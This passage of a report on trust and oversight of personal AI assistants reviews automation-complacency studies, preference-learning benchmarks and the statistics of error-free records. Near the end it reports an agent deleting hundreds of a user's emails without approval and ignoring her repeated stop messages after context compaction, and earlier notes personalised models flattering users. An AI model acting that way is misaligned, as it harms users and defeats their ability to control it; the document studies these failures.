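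Specificity also covers changes over time. Lee found that a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the adjustment as exponential, with the largest change first and smaller ones after it. Suppose a software update cuts an assistant's reliability from 95% to 75%, and each use closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the user's trust and the new reliability. Trust is still about 10 points too high after seven uses and 2 points too high after 22. A user whose assistant sorts email could get within 2 points in a morning, while one who books travel once a month would need nearly two years.

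Task-specific trust is harder with a personal assistant, because the same name and chat window cover every task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people each decide 30 times whether to accept an AI's output. The simulated AI had a fixed accuracy for each of three tasks: correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

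Within a task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule calls for. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, they would typically lower it to about 70%. The experiment therefore supports a weak version of the learning account, in which people learn from results slowly and carry some of what they learn into tasks where it may not apply.

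### How success can erode checking

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Even highly motivated people cannot spend much more than half an hour watching a display on which very little happens. They also lose the skills they would need to take over because they rarely practise them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

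Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America tested how well people watch an automated system while doing other work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults do three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges for malfunctions. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and it fixed the problem. If it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

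Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed the same from block to block, at 87.5% for half the group and 56.25% for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels. The researchers told everyone that the computer would miss some malfunctions, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth block, people whose computer varied in reliability were catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability were still catching few. For the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no malfunctions. The constant-reliability group improved but never reached the other group's level.

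*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the computer's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation", gives the detection rates as 33% when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied.

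At those rates, the more reliable computer can leave more malfunctions unnoticed. If a computer catches 87.5% of malfunctions and the person supervising it catches a third of the rest, about 8% go unnoticed. If the computer catches 72% on average and the person catches 82% of the rest, about 5% go unnoticed.

These experiments are less clear evidence that success causes complacency. In 1992, people whose computer missed seven of every 16 malfunctions did not catch a significantly larger share of malfunctions than people whose computer missed two, even though a computer with a 56% success rate has not built up a long run of good work. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that consistent behavior reinforces that view. But with only 24 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability itself.

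The set-up also gave people little chance to learn. The gauge visibly returned to normal if they caught a malfunction, but if they missed it, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds and nothing bad happened. Many of an assistant's mistakes are similarly hard to learn from. A user may never find out that it declined an invitation she would have accepted.

Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, argued that people who weigh the effort of watching against the chance that something will fail will sensibly miss a few failures. The participants had also been asked to concentrate on something else. But the group with varying reliability caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the other group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting those tasks.

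When watching the gauges was their only job, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency seems to depend on competing demands for attention, which is a concern for personal assistants because people use them to free themselves for other things. Bainbridge describes a watcher who is bored, which is a different problem from the busy watcher Parasuraman describes, and the user of an assistant is more likely to be busy.

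Experience does not seem to eliminate complacency. According to Lee and See, later experiments found the same pattern in highly experienced pilots, and when failures were rare. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice without properly weighing other information, and that people working in teams were prone to it too. These findings are a serious problem for the learning account if it means that time alone will make people good supervisors.

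Trust may not cause people to miss failures. In one study of automation with constant reliability, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent caught 53.4% of failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. But the operators studied by Lee and by Muir and Moray monitored automation less when they trusted it more. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), which surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, found no detectable link between trust and how often they said they checked. Measuring how much people trust an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they catch its mistakes.

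### First impressions and visible errors

Early failures can reduce trust in a system for a long time. In experiments that Lee and See review, people trusted and used automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved. Trust was more resilient when reliability started high and then fell.

People who stop using a system also stop seeing evidence that might change their minds, though this matters more for some systems than others. A pilot can ignore a device that highlights possible targets and still see whether it was right, but an operator who controls a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have done. Maes's early agents avoided this problem by predicting what users would do while the users were still doing the work themselves. An assistant that books restaurants is more like the pump controller, since a user who makes her own bookings doesn't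 learn what the assistant would have chosen.

Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. One user lets the assistant book a table, likes the result and delegates more. Another, only slightly warier, declines and never finds out whether her caution was justified. Lee and See suggest that this feedback may help explain why some people rely on the same automation much more than others do.

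Seeing a system fail can also put people off using it, even when it is better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that title. Across five studies, participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

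This finding is compatible with complacency, even though it looks like the opposite. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's errors, while many of Parasuraman's participants failed to notice the automation's errors. A user could miss a dozen smaller mistakes by an assistant, then give up on it after one embarrassing email.

Dietvorst's participants had also known the algorithm only briefly, so the studies provide little evidence about whether people would return to it over months. Lee's operators gradually regained trust after a one-off fault. When a fault persisted, their trust fell until they understood it and learned to accommodate it. But the operators had to keep running the plant, which gave them a reason to find out what was wrong, unlike someone choosing between two forecasters or a disappointed user who can cancel their subscription to an assistant.

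### The cost of trusting too little

Distrust also has drawbacks, so designers worried about complacency can't assume that more suspicion is always safer. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Dietvorst's participants gave up better forecasts. Someone who distrusts an assistant often loses time, since checking its every action can take longer than doing the work without it.

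Checking is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it costs in effort:

error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > effort per check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches the mistake, and each uncaught mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. Checking saves time overall only if the assistant is wrong more than 2/30 of the time, or about 6.7%. If it is wrong 2% of the time, a user who checks 100 actions spends 200 minutes to save 60. If a mistake would instead take 50 hours to fix, checking saves time whenever the error rate is above about 0.07%, so the same user should keep checking those actions even after a long run of successes.

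Reducing checks is therefore complacent only when people do it because the system seems fine, without considering how often it fails or how much harm a failure would do. The formula also shows why checking out of habit is a poor compromise. Someone who approves every request by reflex catches almost no errors, so even a small effort is wasted.

*Expectation vs Reality in Users' Willingness to Delegate to Digital Assistants* (2023), a survey of 2,500 Americans, linked greater familiarity with digital assistants to lower trust in them and a lower opinion of their usefulness. These users may have learned accurately that their assistants were not very good, or they may have given up on them too soon. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Today's assistants can do much more, so someone who still judges them by an earlier product may be missing out on a lot of useful help.

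### What to look for over months of use

Both accounts predict that people will check a personal assistant less often over the months, so a fall in checking does not show which is right. Suppose an assistant carries out 100 actions a month for a user. It files 80 emails, with one mistake, and makes 20 bookings, with four mistakes. In the first month, the user checks everything and catches all five mistakes. By the sixth month, she checks only 20 actions.

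If she has learned where the assistant fails, she checks the 20 bookings and catches four of the five mistakes. If she has become complacent and checks whichever 20 she happens to notice, she catches one on average. A company that counted only checks and corrections would see 20 checks in both cases but fewer corrections from the complacent user, so her assistant would look more reliable.

The accounts also differ on what should happen when conditions change:

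| Situation | If users learn where it fails | If users become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks go wrong more often | They check those tasks more | They check all tasks less |
| The user has a busy week | They keep the most important checks | They miss more, including serious mistakes |
| An update makes one task less reliable | They check that task more once errors appear | They notice only when an error causes obvious trouble |
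| The assistant takes on a new kind of task | They check it closely at first | They check it as little as familiar tasks |

To test these predictions, researchers need to identify the mistakes users miss. They could have someone independently review a sample of the assistant's work, or plant harmless errors and see who catches them. They would also have to follow the people who quit. If users abandon an assistant after an early visible error, those still using it six months later will disproportionately be people whose first weeks went well. Their high trust would partly reflect who stayed, rather than what they learned from months of use.

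The same person may fit both accounts. She would soon notice that her assistant books noisy restaurants, because she has to sit in them, and she could start checking its choices. But she sees only the flights it shows her, so she might never discover that it leaves out cheaper ones.

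## How well today's assistants infer preferences and notice changes

How much checking an assistant needs depends partly on how well it infers the user's preferences, applies them and notices when they change. A restaurant, for example, is the right choice only if the user wants it, whereas the gauges in Parasuraman's flight simulator were either normal or faulty regardless of what anyone wanted.

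### What one person's history adds

Chen and colleagues found that personal information added very little when predicting which AI answers people in the PRISM dataset would prefer. A model of people in general picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time. Adding information such as a person's survey priorities, written comments or past ratings raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Adding demographic details and experience with AI made the predictions slightly worse.

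People still differ in which answers they like. Longer answers got higher ratings on average, but the strength of this effect varied a lot, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation across people of 0.17. If the effect follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. It is hard to tell who does, though. People had a median of six conversations each, and when the researchers estimated each person's tastes from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Simulated people with stable differences in taste produced correlations about as low, so a shortage of data is enough to explain the result.

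A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives a rough idea of how much history would be enough. If two equal batches of data produce estimates that correlate at r, then with k times as much data per batch they should correlate at:

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For the effect of length, the simulated correlation between batches of about three conversations was 0.044. The formula gives 0.5 when k is about 22, or roughly 65 conversations. Someone who talks to an assistant daily would reach that number in just over two months, provided their tastes stay the same. The gain of 0.13 points may therefore describe an assistant that has had only a few conversations with its user. No PRISM participant had more than seven conversations, so the data can't show what happens later.

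In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. Two years after the original PRISM study, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries to chat side by side with four unlabelled versions of Llama, Meta's open language model. The first was the ordinary release. The second had extra training on the pooled PRISM ratings. The third had similar training and also received, before each prompt, a short code learned from the participant's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant in words, which is how most commercial assistants personalise their answers.

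On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the ordinary one and the individual version 5.78 points above it. The pooled version therefore achieved three-quarters of the improvement without using any information about the individual. The difference between the two, 1.46 points before rounding, was statistically significant, but people were not significantly more likely to rank the individual version first. The version with a written description scored 3.61 points below the ordinary one, largely because it wrote shorter answers. The models were fairly small, and a larger one might make better use of a description.

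Some of the improvement may have come from pleasing people rather than understanding them better. Both trained versions flattered people more, agreed with them more, and acted more like a friend than the versions without this training. People rated answers with these traits higher, at least in conversations lasting a few minutes.

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which version each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the person's stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four. An assistant that treats attention as a sign of preference would therefore often be wrong. Participants also preferred to be asked. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit judgments at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking.

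### When a few answers go a long way

History helped much more in a study of permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. In each scenario, participants decided whether it could share a piece of data with a tool, such as a passport scan with a travel-booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A language model then predicted their answers to other scenarios.

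The model was right 66.9% of the time when it had only a person's demographic details, experience of AI and attitudes to privacy. Adding the person's answers from one to four scenarios raised this to 77.7%. It reached 85.1% when the model used all the available history, from four to sixteen scenarios, along with data from people who had answered similarly. When the model made predictions only where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered just 25.9% of requests.

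The model without history is a weak baseline. About 69% of the scored answers were "always", so a program that guessed "always" every time would have beaten it. The full system beat that simple guess by about 16 points, which is still far more than personal information added in PRISM.

One reason is that the decisions were alike. About 85% of participants either allowed every request about entertainment or refused every one, and the same was true of smart-home devices, so one decision revealed a lot about the next. In PRISM, by contrast, each conversation was on a new subject and the AI answers differed in many ways at once. People also judge AI answers inconsistently. When PRISM-X participants first rated and then ranked the same four conversations, their top choices agreed only 68.8% of the time. This inconsistency limits how well even a perfect record of someone's ratings can predict their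 choices.

Permissions were harder to predict when the stakes were higher. Only 32–44% of participants were fully consistent about shopping, finance or travel. One person generally shared data about travel, health and the home but withheld it for finance, shopping and social life. The model predicted that person's permissions correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Wu and colleagues also scored only the answers "always" and "never", which together made up less than half of the total. This left out the cases where an assistant would most need help, in which people wanted it to ask again. The 85.1% therefore covers only matters on which people had already settled on a rule, and a real assistant would first have to work out which matters those are. Even on those matters, the assistant would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never".

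Predicting people's answers is also different from protecting their interests. In total, 97% of participants agreed at least once to share something the task didn't require. These were real people responding to imaginary scenarios, so they lost nothing by being careless.

An assistant can sometimes carry preferences over from one kind of decision to another. In *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 used people's Amazon reviews to predict how many stars they would give home and kitchen products. Without any reviews, its predictions were off by 0.43 stars on average. Reviews of electronics cut the error to 0.30, perhaps because brand and durability matter in both categories. Reviews of books hardly helped. Combining reviews of electronics, books and personal care products gave an error of 0.35, worse than electronics alone, but worked best for ranking products by how much the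 person would like them.

These opinions are valuable evidence because they come from real people and were collected over years, but the reviewers were unusually keen, with at least 50 reviews in some categories and at least 1,000 in others. Similarity between products is also an imperfect guide to which preferences will carry over. Work and holiday flights are similar, but the travel assistant described earlier was wrong to infer preferences for one from the other.

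### Knowing a preference and applying it

Many earlier tests mostly measured how well assistants find information. Zhang and colleagues argue that tests such as PrefEval (2025), which used conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), relied on invented users and often required only finding a single fact in a long text. An assistant also has to use the facts it finds to make a decision.

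Storing preferences in a memory system can help with one decision and hurt with another. When GPT-5 predicted a person's book ratings from their entire history, it was off by 0.33 stars. All five memory systems that Zhang and colleagues tested increased this error by 0.01 to 0.10 stars, but all five improved GPT-5's ranking of books the person might want. Predicting a rating may depend on many weak clues spread across the history, some of which a summary discards, while ranking may benefit when the system removes clutter.

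*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use preferences while carrying out tasks. The agents ordered deliveries, arranged visits to local businesses and booked travel for 56 simulated users. These users had more than 2,000 preferences in all, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The researchers scattered evidence of the preferences across conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews, mixed with plenty of irrelevant activity. Some preferences changed between tasks.

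The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 50.3% of the time when it could read the whole history. This fell to 45.4% when it relied on its own notes and to 43.0% when a search system picked out relevant records. It was also inconsistent with the full history, succeeding at least once in four attempts on 66% of tasks but all four times on only 34%.

When the researchers gave agents the user's true preferences, the average for the Claude models rose from 46.0% to 51.2%, and for the DeepSeek models from 44.1% to 52.7%. This eliminated only about a tenth of Claude's failures and 15% of DeepSeek's. Some of the remaining failures were mistakes with tools. In others, the agent had the preference but neglected it, for instance by choosing something popular or highly rated instead. So even if a user checks the assistant's profile of them and finds it entirely correct, the assistant may still make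 the wrong choice.

Agents did even worse when they had to notice that they were missing information. For example, if a user likes to eat outdoors but only in dry weather, the agent has to check the forecast or ask before it books a table. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, because agents often went ahead without the missing information. GPT-4.1 both played the users and judged the results, so the exact percentages may not hold for real customers. The small benefit of knowing the true preferences is more informative, since both conditions used the same simulated users and judge.

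### Noticing that a preference has changed

An outdated preference can be harder to handle than a missing one, because the assistant has evidence for it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations averaging about 163,000 tokens. Software gave each user a set of preferences and a series of life events that changed some of them, then wrote conversations that mentioned the events without stating the new preferences. For each of the 4,245 test questions, a model had to choose which of five replies best fitted the user's current preference.

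One simulated user runs a restaurant. After a break-up in September, she says she likes stories and vivid images. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award and she decides to run for city council. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. According to the answer key, she now wants a step-by-step plan, so an assistant that responded with a story would be following an outdated preference.

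The test distinguishes failing to find a preference from missing a change in it. For questions about a changed preference, one of the four wrong replies fits the old preference. If a model never found the preference in the history, it should choose that reply in about a quarter of its mistakes, because nothing favors it over the other three. It should choose that reply more often if it found the preference but missed the change. Questions about unchanged preferences provide a comparison, because the model only has to find the preference and apply it.

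Each of the 25 models chose the outdated reply in significantly more than a quarter of its mistakes, and the average was more than a third. The pattern was stronger when the relevant preference was at most two weeks old, so long histories are not the only cause. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is keeping track of change.

Their own results give reason to doubt this. On average, the models correctly answered 25.1% of questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of questions about unchanged ones. Even if they had done as well on changed preferences as on unchanged ones, they would still have got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. The models do fail to update, but they have much more trouble finding and applying preferences at all.

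The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. According to the paper's abstract, most models scored at or below the 20% expected from guessing, but in the detailed results, ten of the 25 scored below 20% and the overall average was 26.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the scores below 20% to models favoring outdated replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on questions about unchanged preferences, which had no outdated reply.

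The way the researchers selected questions probably contributed. They kept a question only if five AI models all got it wrong without seeing the full history. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, but it also removed many where the most obvious reply was correct. A model that defaulted to the obvious reply would then score lower than one that guessed at random.

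The answer key may not always be right, either. In two rounds of checks during development, the majority choice of three human annotators matched the key 63.7% and 56.4% of the time. Some annotators disagreed because more than one reply could reasonably fit the preference. In the restaurant owner's case, the reply marked correct starts by telling her to picture the Liberty Bell, which is not a step-by-step plan. A thoughtful friend might not have guessed that running for office had changed what she found comforting. The friend could have asked her, but the multiple-choice format did not allow questions.

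Real people's broad wishes for AI seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM-X participants how they had described their ideal AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that the description still fitted, though 47% edited it. Their wishes seemed to hold even though the share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. HorizonBench covers narrower preferences, which may change more often, but its designers chose how often they change in the benchmark, so it can't show how often a real assistant faces such changes.

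Stronger models released since this test may do much better, though newer models did not always score higher on it. GPT-4o scored 24.6%, while the later GPT-5 scored 13.5%.

### Acting on a preference that may be out of date

An assistant that can recognise when it is unsure doesn't have to guess whether a preference has changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who first says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things. Her first preference is settled until the bakery remark makes it uncertain, and her last remark revises it.

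The researchers distinguish five ways an assistant can respond: acting on the preference, asking for more information, checking whether the preference still holds, offering options without committing to one, or changing course. To find out which responses suit each situation, they asked human annotators to choose between replies in 500 conversations in five languages. When a preference was settled, the annotators chose the reply that acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose that reply only 9% of the time and split most of their choices almost evenly among asking, checking and offering options.

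Eight AI models then wrote their own replies to simulated users. The table compares the annotators' choices with the models' averages. In the last column, the models only had to pick a suitable reply from four, two of which were suitable.

| Preference | People chose to act on it | Models mainly acted on it | Models' own reply was suitable | Models picked a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90% | 83% | 83% | 90% |
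| Uncertain | 9% | 59% | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% | 48% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 did best, replying suitably in 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones. The models could usually pick out a good reply, so they did not entirely lack the relevant knowledge. They were weak at choosing a strategy themselves, but carried one out successfully 95% of the time when the researchers told them which to use.

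The scoring counts only the main strategy in each reply, so it misses the question or alternative that many replies included when they acted on an uncertain preference. It also ignores the harm a mistake would do. By Horvitz's rule, an assistant that is 60% sure someone still likes savoury food can reasonably suggest a savoury snack, though it shouldn't order a non-refundable banquet. The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models would cause trouble, but it suggests that they don't adjust their behaviour enough when the evidence weakens.

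Dey and colleagues tried to fix this by explaining the strategies, supplying the user's preference history, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and choosing the best of five replies, but none of these methods consistently helped. Giving examples increased suitable replies by 4.7% for revised preferences but reduced them by 3.4% for settled ones. The examples seem to have made the models more cautious in general rather than better at telling when caution was needed.

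Training worked better. The researchers could usually tell from a model's internal activity whether a preference was settled, uncertain or revised, but this information had little connection to the model's choice of strategy. They therefore trained four small open models to use it when choosing. A simple classifier read each model's internal activity near the start of a reply and estimated which strategy it was about to use. The model received a higher reward when these estimates matched the mix of strategies that people preferred in that situation.

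Before training, the four models averaged 48.0% suitable replies across the three situations. Ordinary training that rewarded good replies raised this to 55.5%, and adding the new reward raised it to 65.5%. The improvement carried over to simulated users not used in training. But the share of replies that a simulated user found acceptable rose only from 43.5% with ordinary training to 48.0% with the new reward. GPT-5.4 still did better than the trained models without this training, at 73%. The training also required labels showing which preferences were settled, and real conversations don't have these labels.

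### What a test on real users would need

VitaBench, HorizonBench and much of Dey and colleagues' study depend on simulated users. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues directly tested how far to trust such simulations by also having GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's profile. As a group, the simulated participants who held their own conversations ranked the four versions of Llama in the same order as the real participants did. They were much worse at representing individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite version only 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% when it held its own, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

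A newer model might imitate people better, but simulated users seem more suitable for comparing assistants than for estimating how well an assistant will learn a particular person's preferences.

To estimate that, researchers could follow real users of one assistant for at least six months, long enough to collect far more than six conversations from each. They would occasionally ask each user what they wanted, whether this had changed recently and how bad a wrong choice would be. They would ask before the assistant made a suggestion, because the suggestion could influence the answers. The assistant would separately record its prediction and whether it would act or ask.

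The researchers would then compare the assistant's predictions with those from a model of people in general and from a copy of the assistant whose memory stopped after the first month. They would also ask the user some of the same questions again a few days later to see how consistent the user's answers were.

Suppose that, on preferences the user says have changed, the general model is right 50% of the time, the copy with the old memory 35% and the current assistant 60%, and that the user's two answers agree 80% of the time. Knowing the user would then make the assistant 10 percentage points more accurate than the general model, and keeping that knowledge up to date would make it 25 points more accurate than the copy with the old memory. It could perhaps gain another 20 points before matching the user's own consistency. Until it caught up with the change, the assistant would have served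 this user worse than one that knew nothing about them.

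## How much a good record proves

An assistant that often misjudges preferences can still go weeks without an obvious mistake, and a user deciding whether to stop checking its work may have only those weeks to judge by. Surgeons faced a similar problem when keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, and some reported long series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that after n operations without a complication, the complication rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

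### Thirty results without an error

Suppose a user checks thirty of her assistant's actions and finds them all correct. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would pass all thirty checks 55% of the time. At a failure rate of 9.5%, the chance falls to 5%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would produce so clean a record less than one time in twenty. For n clean checks:

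upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A Bayesian estimate is more encouraging. It can start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first check. With that prior, after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next action is correct is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After thirty successes, that is 31/32, or about 97%.

| Checked actions, all correct | Average estimate of failure rate | 95% upper limit |
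|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5% | 39% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 149 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The two estimates differ because the Bayesian one is an average and the other is an upper limit, close to a worst case. The Bayesian calculation also gives an upper limit, which is 9.2% after thirty successes, almost the same as the other estimate. Most of the probability is on low failure rates, which pulls the average down, but there is still a one-in-five chance that the assistant fails more than 5% of the time.

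The average is the right number for deciding whether to let the assistant take one more action. A standing permission covers many actions, which all share the same unknown failure rate. Over the next 100 actions, the user should expect about three errors. The chance of ten or more is 6% because she doesn't know the rate, compared with about 0.1% if she knew it was exactly 1/32. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, 2002) likewise recommend using the average for a single prediction and the whole range of possible rates for decisions about a group of cases.

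They also show that using the upper limit everywhere can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n limit as the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their average estimate of that rate, which also drew on what experts knew about the test, was lower, so it gave a 5.3% chance.

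*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the limits also become too pessimistic when combined. If a booking takes three steps, each with thirty clean checks, combining the three Bayesian limits of 9.2% suggests that up to 25% of bookings could fail. Calculating the whole booking's limit directly gives 18%.

### Only checked results count

If the user looked at only six of the thirty actions, n is six and the limit is 39%. She has no evidence about the other 24, though they may well have been correct. The six count fully only if she picked them at random. Thirty correct bookings of the same weekly train are also closer to one test than to thirty.

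She may check an action and still miss an error in it. If she catches half the errors in the actions she checks, thirty clean checks leave the limit at 19%. If she catches one in ten, the limit is 95%, and the first error she catches will be, on average, the tenth the assistant has made in those actions. The assistant's record then proves almost nothing, although she can't tell it from a perfect one.

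Some results are hard to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, braking may still have been unnecessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. It is just as hard to judge whether an assistant was right to decline an invitation.

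Salako and Muhammad also found that records that count failures but omit their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If an assistant's log shows two errors in 200 emails, they could be two typos or two confidential emails sent to the wrong person.

### When the work changes

All these calculations assume that future actions resemble the ones the user checked. That assumption fails most obviously when the assistant is given a new kind of task. It can also fail without any visible change in the task, if the user's preferences change or if the purpose does, as when the travel assistant went from booking work flights to booking a family holiday.

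Higher stakes require a longer record, even if the failure rate stays the same. By the threshold described earlier, an assistant should be 99.9% sure before it gives a stranger the user's address. Bringing the upper limit on its failure rate down to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 checked successes, a record almost no one could build by selling keyboards. Ruling out deadly accidents takes far more evidence. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a driverless car design would need 275 million test miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills about one person per 100 million miles.

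A new model version may change the failure rate on every task at once. The user can then give the old record partial weight instead of discarding it or counting all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a driverless car's clean record in winter should count when it starts driving in summer. In the paper's example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter trials are worth about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter trials eventually makes hardly any difference.

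The example changes the season but keeps the car's software fixed, so the figure of 120 isn't a rule for model updates. The direction of the change would matter for updates too. The old record helps because the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. A user who moves an assistant from small purchases to large ones, or from a quiet inbox to a busy one, usually has no grounds for assuming that.

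Widening an assistant's permissions gradually can hide the problem. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes "practical drift", in which people loosen one safeguard after another and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Someone who lets an assistant file emails, then answer them, then make purchases may feel reassured by ninety clean results. But if she checked thirty of each, only thirty of those results involve purchases, and the upper limit on the error rate for purchases is still 9.5%.

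### Summer Yue's two inboxes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. It had worked well for weeks on a "toy" inbox she used for testing. When she pointed it at her real inbox with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", it deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

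Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces the messages Yue sent to try to stop the agent. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said the weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

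Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She said the summary left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

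According to Yue, her tests on a toy inbox had never covered what went wrong. She might have checked a thousand suggestions there, but if none followed a compaction, they could not rule out any failure rate for suggestions that did.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on her case. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary. Even if the 100 clean sessions were all independent, they would have put the upper limit on the rate of unapproved deletions at 3%, a tenth of the rate after compaction.

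Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only problem. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Keeping a separate list of constraints and attaching it to each summary preserved more than 90%.

Newer models can still have this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found that about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents kept track of the goal and their progress because they could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A user who judged such an agent by its finished work could therefore keep seeing a good record after the agent had lost her safeguards.

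After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval before acting. That promise adds nothing to its record until someone tests it on another large enough inbox.

### When an assistant gains from sounding sure

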